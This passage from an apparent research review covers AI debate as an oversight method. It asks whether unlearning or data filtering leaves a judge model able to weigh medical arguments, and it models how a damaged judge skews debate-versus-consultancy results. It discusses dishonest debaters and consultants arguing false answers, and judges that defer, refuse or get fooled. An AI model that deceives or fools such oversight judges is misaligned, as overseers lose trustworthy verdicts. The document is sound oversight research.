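Medicine would be a harder case than a set of invented authors, though. The text about Al-Kuwaiti contains everything needed to answer the question, but a medical passage usually leaves gaps that the original model fills with its own knowledge. For example, it may infer that a trial which stopped early overstates the drug's benefit. Training the judge to match the original's answers could teach it to make the same inference, which a lay person would not. Ko and colleagues saw a more severe version of this when they used KL divergence to repair an unlearned model and most of the harmful answers came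 back. One precaution would be to limit this training to questions whose answers the passage states outright.

The added term could also make a judge too trusting. In Peng and colleagues' training examples, the supplied text is correct and the right response is to rely on it. In a debate with two opposing answers, at least one debater argues for something false. A judge trained only on reliable passages has not practiced doubting them, and might accept whichever claim answers the question most directly.

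### Telling one medical field from another

Extraction can succeed even when a model represents the text's subject only vaguely. Rathi and Radford studied these vaguer representations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. If a probe can separate two kinds of text, the activations contain information that distinguishes them.

They first trained probes to tell medical tokens from non-medical ones. Models that had never trained on medical content were only slightly worse at this than unfiltered models, and the difference shrank as the models grew. They then tried to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers, using text from medRxiv, a medical preprint site. The token-filtered models did substantially worse at this than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered models.

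Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model mainly learns to distinguish text it has trained on from text it has not. The model can then recognize medical text as unfamiliar, but has trouble telling one part of medicine from another. This lets a developer train it to refuse medical questions in general, but not to refuse questions about one medical field while answering those about another.

A judge needs finer distinctions than that. In the debate about the blood-pressure drug, one side might defend the drug's safety for the kidneys by quoting a trial in patients with a different disease. A judge that can't tell one kind of medical text from another could easily miss that the trial is irrelevant. Most lay people would do better, at least with fields as different as neurology and infectious disease, because they know that strokes aren't contagious.

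The sample answers from Rathi and Radford's largest models hint at the same confusion. Asked how to treat an arterial thrombus, which is a blood clot, the model trained with loss masking described it as a type of infection. This is only one answer, but it's a mistake one would expect from a model that can recognise medicine but can't tell medical concepts apart.

The probe result comes from models with 61 million parameters, the smallest in the main experiments. Larger models might separate the fields better, as they did with medical and non-medical text, but filtering also removed more of their medical ability, so the problem could persist. A probe also measures what a model can distinguish without an explanation. In a debate, the opponent can point out that a cited trial concerned another disease, and a judge with intact reading comprehension might understand the objection.

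The choice between the two versions of token filtering probably matters here too. Rathi and Radford note that a model trained with loss masking might still learn something about medical words from seeing them in context, and removal is meant to prevent this. The loss-masked model should therefore be better at reading a medical transcript than the model trained with removal, although its closed-book answers were hardly better.

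### From finding an answer to judging an argument

Even a perfect score on an open-book test wouldn't show that a model can judge a debate. The test supplies one accurate text, so a model can do well by choosing the option that the text supports. In a debate, each side supplies a text that supports its own answer, so the same strategy produces a tie.

A simple calculation shows what extraction can and cannot guarantee. Suppose a judge takes in both sides' arguments with probability e and otherwise guesses between two answers. When it does take them in, it chooses the right answer with probability w. Its accuracy is then

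A = e·w + (1 − e)/2.

A judge that nearly always understands what it reads but cannot weigh it (e = 0.95, w = 0.5) scores 50%. A judge that could weigh arguments very well but can hardly read them (e = 0.05, w = 0.9) scores 52%. Since w cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed (1 + e)/2, so a very low e rules a judge out, though a high e doesn't guarantee that it will work. An open-book score is only a rough guide to e, because a debate transcript is longer and more confusing than an abstract.

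A judge does not always need medical knowledge to weigh claims, since arithmetic alone can show that some are false. But some conflicts are harder to see. One debater might quote a report that creatinine rose, and the other a report that the kidneys' filtration rate held steady. A judge with no medical knowledge may not notice the tension until a debater explains that creatinine builds up when the kidneys filter less. The judge then has to apply that explanation to both reports, which takes much more than finding a number in one of them. Neither the open-book test nor Peng and colleagues' questions required this.

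Document filtering has the best support so far as a way to produce a judge that can learn from a debate. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use unfamiliar biology when it was provided to them, and document-filtered models also did better than token-filtered ones at telling medical fields apart. Token filtering removes medical knowledge more thoroughly, but the probe results suggest it may leave a judge unable to tell what a medical argument is about.

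RMU and circuit breaking, in their usual form, are poor choices because they damage the judge's ability to read about the removed subject, which debate depends on. Plain gradient ascent did no better in Peng and colleagues' test. Adding their extra term to RMU might produce a usable judge without training a model from scratch, but someone would first have to show that the method can remove a whole science and that the judge can still disbelieve what it reads.

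The models from *Deep Ignorance* are publicly available, so a first test of how they weigh conflicting claims would be easy to run. An experimenter could give them two conflicting summaries of the same biology paper, one with internally inconsistent figures, and see whether they prefer the consistent one. Repeating the test on a subject that was not filtered out would show how much of any failure comes from the missing biology and how much from the models' general weakness.

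## Whether reasoning survives the loss of facts

A judge can understand every sentence in a medical debate and still draw the wrong conclusion. Removing medical facts from the judge could harm its reasoning in three ways.

The simplest way that losing facts can impair a judge's reasoning is by removing a premise it needs. A judge that no longer knows the link between creatinine and kidney function cannot infer from a rise in creatinine that the kidneys may be failing, however well it reasons. A debater can fix this by stating the link.

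Missing practice is harder to repair. Medical papers are full of arguments about control groups, missing patients and chance results. A model that never reads them might be worse at weighing evidence about anything, including fertilisers or teaching methods. Unlearning could also undo practice a model has already had, because methods such as gradient ascent suppress words like "therefore" and "compared with" that link the steps of a medical paper's argument. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, say that simple methods often harm general ability because they also suppress tokens irrelevant to the knowledge being removed.

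A model may use the same weights for the facts and for a skill. In that case, removing the facts damages the skill, even if the model learned it from entirely different texts.

### The steps in a drug debate

Suppose a trial gave the blood-pressure drug to 200 people with kidney disease and a placebo to another 200. Creatinine rose in 40 people in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group. One debater argues that the drug harms the kidneys. The other replies that the difference is due to chance and that a small rise is harmless anyway.

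| Step in the judge's reasoning | What it needs | Can a debater supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rates are 20% and 15%, a gap of five points | Arithmetic | Yes, but the judge has to check it |
| A rise in creatinine can mean that the kidneys are filtering less | Medical knowledge | Yes |
| Some blood-pressure drugs raise creatinine slightly at first without lasting harm | Pharmacology | Yes, though the opponent may dispute it |
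| A five-point gap between groups of 200 could be chance | A statistical habit and some arithmetic | Partly |
| The patients who dropped out may have been the sickest | A statistical habit | Only if a debater thinks of it |
| A debater who first denied any rise and now calls it harmless has changed position | Everyday logic | The opponent can point it out |

The standard error of the gap is √(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.038, so five points is only about 1.3 standard errors. Few lay people would calculate this, but many would ask whether 40 against 30 is much of a difference. Removing the medical papers might also remove a judge's habit of checking whether a difference is large.

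A judge that is weak in one skill can get a long argument wrong. If a verdict depends on six steps, and the judge gets each right 95% of the time independently of the others, it gets all six right 74% of the time. If its accuracy on one arithmetic step falls to 65%, it gets all six right only half the time.

### Arithmetic fell while logic held

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a language model to suppress passages it had memorised from its training text, then measured what else it lost. Their experiment provides the most detailed evidence on which abilities depend on the same kind of weights as stored facts, although it did not remove knowledge of a particular subject.

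Curvature measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. The loss on a memorised passage is very sensitive to a few directions, but those directions differ between passages, so their curvature is low when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that many texts rely on keep a fairly high curvature.

For a weight matrix W, Merullo and colleagues collected the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output. They calculated the averages A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. With v_j and μ_j for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A, and u_i and λ_i for those of G, they rewrote the matrix as

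W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j,

and estimated the curvature of each component as λ_i μ_j. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, they did this to two matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

| Task | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
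| TriviaQA, general knowledge from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics in words | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Counting the objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Boolean expressions (true, false, and, or, not) | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Working out the order of three objects from clues | 56.4% | 60.8% |
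| Working out who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% |

The edited model lost facts and arithmetic but could still make short deductions from supplied premises. It also kept most of its ability to read. Providing the article raised its TriviaQA score by seven points, though it had not helped the original model.

In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same working as the original, including the correct numbers to add, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The third explanation, shared weights, seems the natural one, because the problem states every premise and the model had already practised arithmetic in training. Merullo and colleagues also consider that a model of this size may memorise sums, in which case 20 + 80 + 160 = 260 is itself a kind of fact and the edit did remove a premise.

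On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%. Guessing among ten options would give 10%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Its computer science score hardly changed, going from 26.1% to 26.3%, while its health score fell from 34.5% to 30.1%.

Some of the evidence that logic survived is weaker. The same suite includes tasks in which people swap three, five or seven objects and the model must say who ends up with what. The original model scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2%, almost exactly what guessing would give, so there was no ability for the edit to damage. The 4.8-point gain on Boolean expressions is the largest among 27 tasks, so it may be partly luck.

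Scoring only final answers can also hide bad reasoning. Merullo and colleagues present the Boolean problem "False or not (True) and False" as an example of improvement. The edited model wrongly grouped the terms as "(False or not True) and False", then evaluated the bracket as true when it is false. It still reached the right answer because, with that grouping, the final "and False" makes the whole expression false regardless of the bracket's value. A debate judge that reasons this way would sometimes reach a correct verdict for reasons unrelated to the debate.

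It's also unclear how general the link between facts and arithmetic is. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which switches off individual weights to make particular memorised passages less likely. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of similar passages to 6.0% while lowering GSM8K only to 61.0% and multi-step arithmetic only to 27.2%, so a model can lose memorised text without losing much arithmetic. But BalancedSubnet also barely affected general knowledge, with TriviaQA at 76.6%, and it left 60% of a separate set of memorised quotations intact. It did more damage to the model's ability to judge whether sentences about sport are plausible, lowering that score from 84.0% to 66.4%.

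Medical facts and arithmetic can both depend on low-curvature directions without depending on the same ones. The experiment shows that a broad edit of these directions removes both, but not whether a narrow edit aimed at pharmacology would also remove arithmetic.

Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, was almost unchanged after the edit, while accuracy on rarer ones, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78% relative to the original. This is encouraging for lay judges, because a medical judge that kept the common facts and lost the rare ones would resemble a lay person more than one that had lost both.

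### Models that reason before they answer

The strongest current judges write out a chain of reasoning before their verdict. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether older unlearning methods work on models that reason this way. They used RMU and negative preference optimisation to remove the WMDP knowledge from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and science questions (GPQA Diamond).

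RMU significantly lowered all three scores, and negative preference optimisation reduced all three to zero. The mathematics problems don't require any virology, so missing knowledge of it cannot explain those losses. The GPQA result is less clear because some of the questions are about biology. However, guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so the model that scored zero must have stopped producing usable answers, which is a more basic failure than reasoning badly.

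Unlearning also affected answers and reasoning differently. Wang and colleagues applied RMU to a smaller model with eight billion parameters and had another language model grade its chains of reasoning on WMDP questions. By that grading, 19.7% of the chains still contained knowledge relevant to the question. Some of these ruled out wrong options or supported the right one. A medical judge could therefore fail a multiple-choice pharmacology test and still use pharmacology in its reasoning about a debate.

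Wang and colleagues designed R²MU to prevent this. It extends RMU by also pushing the model's activations on reasoning about the removed subject towards random vectors. It also trains the model on worked chains of reasoning to protect its general reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that R²MU removes sensitive reasoning while preserving the model's ability to reason.

By contrast, when Maccoby and Wang (2026) applied R²MU to questions about invented authors in *REDaCT*, the model's reasoning collapsed into repetitive, incoherent or truncated text on 95% to 100% of those about the forgotten authors. Asked what inspired one author to write about health, the model repeated fragments such as "to become" and never finished its reasoning or gave an answer.

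The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues used mathematics and science questions to test whether reasoning survived outside the removed subject. According to Maccoby and Wang, the reasoning chains that R²MU uses to protect this ability are also about mathematics. The collapse occurred on the removed subject, where R²MU deliberately scrambles reasoning. Maccoby and Wang were promoting a competing method and may not have found the best settings for R²MU, but an effect on nearly every question is hard to attribute to tuning alone. The second result matters more for a medical judge, because the judge could solve olympiad problems and still be unable to complete its reasoning about kidneys.

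REDaCT, the competing method, does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the model's reasoning sentence by sentence. When it finds a sentence that reveals information the model is meant to forget, REDaCT deletes everything from that sentence onwards and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards another continuation. Maccoby and Wang report no reasoning collapse.

However, REDaCT trains the model to continue with a polite refusal. In the paper's example, the model restates the question and then says it doesn't know. That is coherent, and it may be what a privacy regulator wants, but the model isn't reasoning about the subject. If a debater told a REDaCT judge that creatinine had risen, the judge would have to repeat this in its reasoning, and the classifier might treat the repetition as a leak. The judge could then decline to give a verdict on evidence it had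 just read.

### Checking the reasoning instead of the answer

The studies so far mostly infer the quality of reasoning from final answers. In *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) graded the reasoning itself in models that take both images and text. Their measure, reasoning capability retention (RCR), is the share of reasoning chains that Gemini-2.5-Flash accepts as valid in at least two of three attempts. A valid chain must be coherent, support its conclusion, and use only the profile or image supplied with the question.

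That last condition makes RCR stricter than a test of logic, since a true fact from outside the material counts as an error. It also brings the measure closer to a judge's job, which is to reason from the debate and not from memory. But the questions are much simpler than a debate. They are about people's jobs, homes and hobbies, and the images show those people.

Every weight-changing method lowered RCR on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, both for the 5% of profiles that the model was supposed to forget and for other material. The methods included gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and two designed for multimodal models. An adapted version of R²MU did severe damage, and the model's reasoning often degenerated into repetitions of "wait" or "thinking". Li, Yao and colleagues had extended R²MU to the component that connects images to text, which may have contributed to the damage.

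R²MU badly damaged the model's reasoning but changed its accuracy little. On multiple-choice questions about retained profiles, the original model scored 54.1% and the R²MU model 52.8%. The R²MU model had not forgotten much either, with accuracy on the unwanted profiles falling only from 60.7% to 57.0%. An experimenter who looked only at these scores might conclude that the method had done almost nothing.

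Li, Yao and colleagues propose R-MUSE, which changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. They compare activations during step-by-step solutions with activations during direct answers to find a set of directions that seem to support reasoning. R-MUSE then steers the model towards refusal along a direction perpendicular to that set. A gate switches the steering off for questions that seem unrelated to the unwanted material. Accuracy on retained profiles was 54.0% with this protection and 34.0% without it.

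The comparison removed the gate as well as the protected directions, so the steering acted on every question. Some of the 20-point difference must therefore come from steering the model when there was nothing to forget. This makes the difference weaker evidence than it appears that forgetting and reasoning share directions inside the model.

The mathematics also limits what the protection can do. R-MUSE rotates the activation vector towards v without changing its length. If the angle between them is θ and the method covers a fraction λ of it, the part of the vector in the reasoning directions shrinks by the factor

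sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ.

For θ = 90° and λ = 0.5, this is about 0.71, so the reasoning part loses 29% of its size. At λ = 1, the reasoning part vanishes. R-MUSE therefore protects reasoning largely by not steering the model on unrelated questions. In a medical debate, the gate would probably activate steering in nearly every turn.

### How far knowledge and reasoning separate

The main evidence that reasoning can be separated from factual knowledge is that models could still make short deductions from stated premises after the curvature edit, including on tasks where the original model did well enough for a loss to show. Models that never trained on dangerous biology also kept their scores on commonsense tests such as PIQA and HellaSwag, though neither test involves weighing evidence.

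Removing individual facts might separate facts from reasoning more cleanly than training against whole papers. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of facts linking two things, such as (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts). After unlearning, the model should not add any of these facts to a conversation unless the prompt contains them. An experimenter would want almost exactly this from a judge, which should not bring in its own facts about creatinine but may use those the debaters state.

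The method has the model list what it knows about the target, then trains against those statements with gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation. Yamashita and colleagues report that it preserves unrelated knowledge and general utility. If the target were creatinine, this kind of unlearning would not target a rule such as "a trial that stops early tends to overstate the benefit", because the rule is not a fact about creatinine. But their experiments concern real and fictional people, and few arguments depend on biographical facts such as where someone went to school. The results may not extend to medicine, which consists of thousands of connected concepts. They also leave procedural knowledge, meaning how to do something, for future work.

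The strongest evidence that reasoning can't be separated from factual knowledge comes from arithmetic, which declined along with factual recall even though it wasn't a target. Removing physics knowledge with RMU also lowered a model's mathematics score. The collapse of reasoning models is weaker evidence because the methods that caused it inject noise or push probabilities down without limit, which can break a model whether or not knowledge and reasoning share anything important.

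Some loss of reasoning within a subject is also realistic. The physics novices who sorted problems by their apparatus lacked the knowledge that experts use to recognize which features matter. A medical judge that overlooks the importance of a kidney measurement may be reasoning like a lay person. But if it adds 20, 80 and 160 to get 220, it has made an arithmetic error that a lay person's lack of medical knowledge would not explain.

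An experimenter can reasonably hope to remove facts from a judge and keep its everyday logic, provided that the method doesn't scramble activations whenever the subject comes up. Arithmetic needs more caution, but a calculator could make up for some of the loss, since the edited model in the sheep problem set up the right sum. The statistical habits in the drug debate are the least certain, because none of these experiments tested whether a model still checks for chance results or missing patients after losing the medical papers that discuss them. A debater can't be relied on to raise a question that would hurt its own side.

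## How a damaged judge changes the result of an oversight experiment

Most debate experiments end by comparing the judge's accuracy under debate with its accuracy under consultancy. Collateral loss generally distorts the difference between the two because it lowers them by different amounts, and a simple model shows why.

### A judge that sometimes gets lost

The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It extends the earlier formula for a judge that either takes in the arguments or guesses, because a lost judge may do something other than guess. The judge follows the arguments with probability c and is then right with probability q. Otherwise it is right with probability g, so its accuracy is

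A = cq + (1 − c)g.

Here c covers everything the judge needs to keep up with a dispute, including reading, arithmetic and short deductions, and collateral loss lowers it.

In the first case, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge that can follow the arguments is right 90% of the time in debate, where an opponent exposes false claims, and 70% of the time in consultancy. A judge that can't follow them guesses, so it is right half the time in both (g = 0.5).

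| | c = 0.7 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 78% | 66% |
| Consultancy | 64% | 58% |
| Debate's advantage | 14 points | 8 points |

The debaters and the questions are the same in both columns, but debate's advantage shrinks by almost half, from 14 points to 8, which also makes it harder to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 160 debates and 160 consultancies for an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point difference, and about 570 of each for an 8-point difference. With 160 of each, the experimenter would detect the 8-point difference only about a third of the time, and would otherwise report that debate had made no clear difference.

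### How the ranking can reverse

In the second case, the consultant chooses which answer to defend and is right 70% of the time. A lost judge defers to it, so g in consultancy is 0.7. A judge that follows the consultant's arguments does slightly better, with q = 0.75. The debate numbers stay the same, because a lost judge facing two opposing debaters can't defer to both.

Lowering c from 0.7 to 0.4 reduces debate's score from 78% to 66%, but consultancy's only from 73.5% to 72%. Debate therefore goes from 4.5 points ahead of consultancy to 6 points behind.

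Writing out the difference between the two protocols shows what happened:

advantage = c(q_debate − q_consultancy) + (1 − c)(g_debate − g_consultancy).

The first bracket compares the protocols for a judge that understands them, and the second for a judge that doesn't. Damage moves weight from the first bracket to the second. In the first case the second bracket was zero, so damage could only shrink the advantage. In the second case it is −0.2, so the result shifts towards consultancy as c falls, and the two protocols tie at c = 4/7 (about 0.57).

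This reversal doesn't make consultancy the better form of oversight. The consultant is right 70% of the time, and the damaged judge scores 72%, so the judge adds only two percentage points. Whenever the judge is confused, it accepts the consultant's answer, right or wrong, so it can catch at most 40% of the wrong answers. Splitting the results by whether the consultant was right would show this failure, which isn't visible in the average.

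Damage can also reverse a ranking without any deference, if it makes one protocol harder to follow than the other. Suppose c in the first case falls to 0.3 in debates but stays at 0.7 in consultancies. Debate then scores 62% and consultancy 64%. Something like this could happen with a judge unlearned by RMU, which scrambles a model's activations when the removed subject comes up. Two debaters who both quote trial reports may use more medical vocabulary than one consultant does, and so disrupt the judge's activations more.

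### Trusting, suspicious and refusing judges

Different removal methods can leave a lost judge with different habits. A model trained to rely on whatever text it receives might believe anyone, while one trained to decline medical questions might give no verdict. The table covers five habits in the second case, where the consultant chooses its side and is right 70% of the time. In the first three rows, the lost judge guesses in debate.

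| What the judge does when lost | Debate's advantage at c = 0.7 | At c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the consultant's answer | +4.5 | −6 |
| Guesses | +10.5 | +6 |
| Rejects the consultant's answer | +16.5 | +18 |
| Refuses in both protocols, and refusals count as wrong | +10.5 | +6 |
| Refuses in both protocols, and the experimenter drops refusals | +15 | +15 |

A suspicious judge makes debate look better relative to consultancy as the damage gets worse. When this judge can't follow the argument in consultancy, it rejects a consultant that is usually right, so it is correct only 30% of the time. This lowers the consultancy score against which debate is compared.

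Dropping refusals is the riskiest choice in practice, because the advantage stays at 15 points however damaged the judge is. It also leaves an unrepresentative sample of questions. A judge that refuses in response to medical terms will mostly give verdicts on questions with few such terms, which are least like a dispute over a blood-pressure drug.

When the experimenter assigns the consultant's answer at random, a judge that always believes the consultant and a judge that never does both score 50%, so neither trust nor suspicion affects the average score. This is a good reason to assign answers, although it makes the consultant less like a real AI system, which would usually defend the answer it believes.

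Elasky and colleagues observed the effect of a suspicious judge in their 2026 study of debates about code and logic. They used macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Their original prompt encouraged the judge to be sceptical. With this prompt, Qwen3.5-35B rejected many more correct programs without catching correspondingly more wrong ones. A simpler prompt raised the consultancy score and left the debate score almost unchanged, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. About half of the original advantage had come from the judge being too hard on consultants. One paragraph of instructions produced this bias, and changing a model's weights could easily do the same.

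### Human and model judges of the same stories

Real experiments with judges of different ability show both patterns from the model. None of these judges had lost knowledge through unlearning or filtering, so they are only proxies for damaged judges.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model judges on questions about QuALITY passages that the judges could not see. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the arguments, choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each message. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words of argument, so that debates would not have an advantage just from being longer.

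| | Human judges | Model judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

Debate helped both human and model judges by 28 points compared with answering alone, but its advantage over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for models. An experimenter with only model judges would have greatly overestimated debate's advantage over consultancy for people. The model judges were especially bad at handling a single adviser who might be lying, so a lower c in the illustration wouldn't fully describe how they differed from people.

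These figures come from 47 questions, so the gap between 10 and 22 points is uncertain. The human judges were also unusually good, since Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and wrote the best explanations. The models date from 2023, so their accuracies are now mostly of historical interest.

The trend is the opposite among the model judges. Khan and colleagues showed identical transcripts from a larger set of 400 questions to models of different strength. The stronger models were clearly more accurate in debate but hardly more accurate in consultancy, so debate's advantage grew with the judge's ability, as in the first case. Yet people were better judges than any of the models, and debate's advantage was smaller for them. The effect of a weaker judge on the comparison therefore depends on which abilities the judge lacks.

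Human judges got 161 of 953 verdicts wrong. Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts behind all 161 and could assign more than one cause to each error. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. The judge had been inattentive in 25% and had reasoned invalidly in only 2%. In consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 74% of the errors and had been too trusting in 14%.

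With competent human judges, most of the errors in debate came from the debaters, and better debaters would have fixed many of them. A judge that can't follow the dispute adds its own errors, and improving the debaters won't remove those.

Longer debates can make a weak judge less accurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4 Turbo's did not. Khan and colleagues attribute the fall to the weaker model's inability to deliberate effectively as the transcript grows. A damaged medical judge might also become less accurate if an experimenter gave it extra rounds in the hope that more explanation would help.

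People and models also differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People judging debates were somewhat underconfident. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident, and it sometimes reversed its verdict, with confidence still above 98%, when the two answers swapped places. This difference matters to an experimenter who plans to discard low-confidence verdicts, because doing so works only if the judge is less confident when it can't tell which answer is right. When people judged fixed debate transcripts, keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

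### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Judges that cannot see the passage depend on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues also tested judges on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Each task had 128 questions. The table compares four judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when answering alone.

| Judge | Debate with a hidden article | Debate with text tasks and nothing hidden |
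|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When no information was hidden from the judge, only a mid-strength judge benefited, and only slightly. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no knowledge that it lacked. Gemma 7B lacked much of the debaters' knowledge, but Kenton and colleagues think it was probably too weak to make much use of it. The two failures look alike in the results but have opposite causes. Removing medical knowledge from a strong model is meant to move it from the last row towards the middle ones, but if the removal also damages the model's reading or reasoning, it may end up in the first row.

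Khan and colleagues saw something similar in earlier trials, where Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 models on MMLU and did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that the judge's ability to deliberate was the bottleneck. The results show how a weak judge can make a protocol look useless, though they provide little evidence about how well debate works today, since all of these models are far behind current ones.

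When Kenton and colleagues asked judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict, accuracy mostly fell or stayed the same. They suggest that weaker judges may have relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better reasoning.

Their examination of individual errors supports the same conclusion. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. Twelve failures from one set of artificial puzzles can't show how common this is, but they differ from the human judges' errors, which mostly started with weak arguments.

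The same study also shows the protocols' ranking changing when the AI picks its own side. When answers were assigned, debate did better than consultancy on average across the tasks. When the consultant or one debater could choose its answer, judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate on the hidden-article tasks, and about equally accurate on the others. They accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they were much better at spotting a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. A model that can read the article usually chooses correctly, so judges saw more right choices than wrong ones.

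This is the arrangement in the second case, where judges defer to a mostly reliable consultant. No experiment has yet shown that damaging a judge turns a win for debate into a loss, but judges clearly do defer in the way that would produce this reversal.

### Judges that check and judges that repeat

The 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues used much stronger models and a slightly different protocol. A proposer writes an answer, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own answer and there is no critic. No model has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

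For each judge, the table shows how often it could solve the tasks alone and how often it had checked the claims before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater / judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Checked in consultancy → debate | Debate's gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 99% → 98% | +14.0, or +7.3 with the simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | 88% → 91% | +14.0 |
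| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | 100% → 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 82% → 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | 67% → 53% | −0.2 |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairings, most of the benefit came from the judge identifying wrong answers. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same.

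Gemini 3 Flash is close to the kind of judge an oversight experiment needs. It could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it could check the critic's claims, and it gained 14 points from debate. gpt-oss-20B could solve more than half of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. The solve rates aren't directly comparable because the two tasks differ in difficulty, but a judge can clearly benefit from debate even when it can't produce an answer itself.

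One of the successful debates shows what the checking involves. The problem was to build a tree, a branching network with n points, so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total s. The proposer's program rejected a total as too small only when s < n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every point except the root is attached directly to it. The judge worked out this minimum for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. No such tree exists, because the minimum for n = 3 is 5, but the program would have treated the request as possible. Without the critic, the judge had tested only the provided examples and one trivial case, and had accepted the program.

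The judge needed working arithmetic and the habit of trying a small example, but it didn't need to know how to write the program. A medical judge would need much the same abilities when a debater tells it that 40 patients out of 200 is not "most of them". If removing medical knowledge damages these abilities, the judge can fail as gpt-oss-20B did when it received a correct objection and dismissed it using a check it had invented.

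Debate may have failed in the last two pairings for another reason. The critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain from listening. Both problems occurred together, and five pairings aren't enough to separate their effects. A judge whose medical knowledge has been removed would probably have only one of these problems. Its debaters would know far more medicine than it does, but it might not be able to check what they say. None of the five pairings tested that combination.

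### Making up a world the judge has never heard of

Experimenters can also ensure that a judge lacks knowledge of a subject by inventing the subject. In one small experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a description of about one page for each of three fictional continents, covering political systems and history. The experimenter then generated 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economic position relative to another's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which had not seen the description, was either another copy of Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

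The judge could also ask another model a limited number of yes-or-no questions. That model had the description and could reply that the description didn't address the point. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, over 318 debates in each of the first four columns and 39 in the last.

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
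| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

A little fact-checking made both judges worse. The larger judge was wrong in about 6 debates when it could check nothing and in about 28 when it could check one claim. In roughly 60% of the verdicts that went wrong after checking, this judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty without dispute. According to the description, it had paid, and the text didn't mention a dispute. The fact-checker should have replied that the text didn't address the point.

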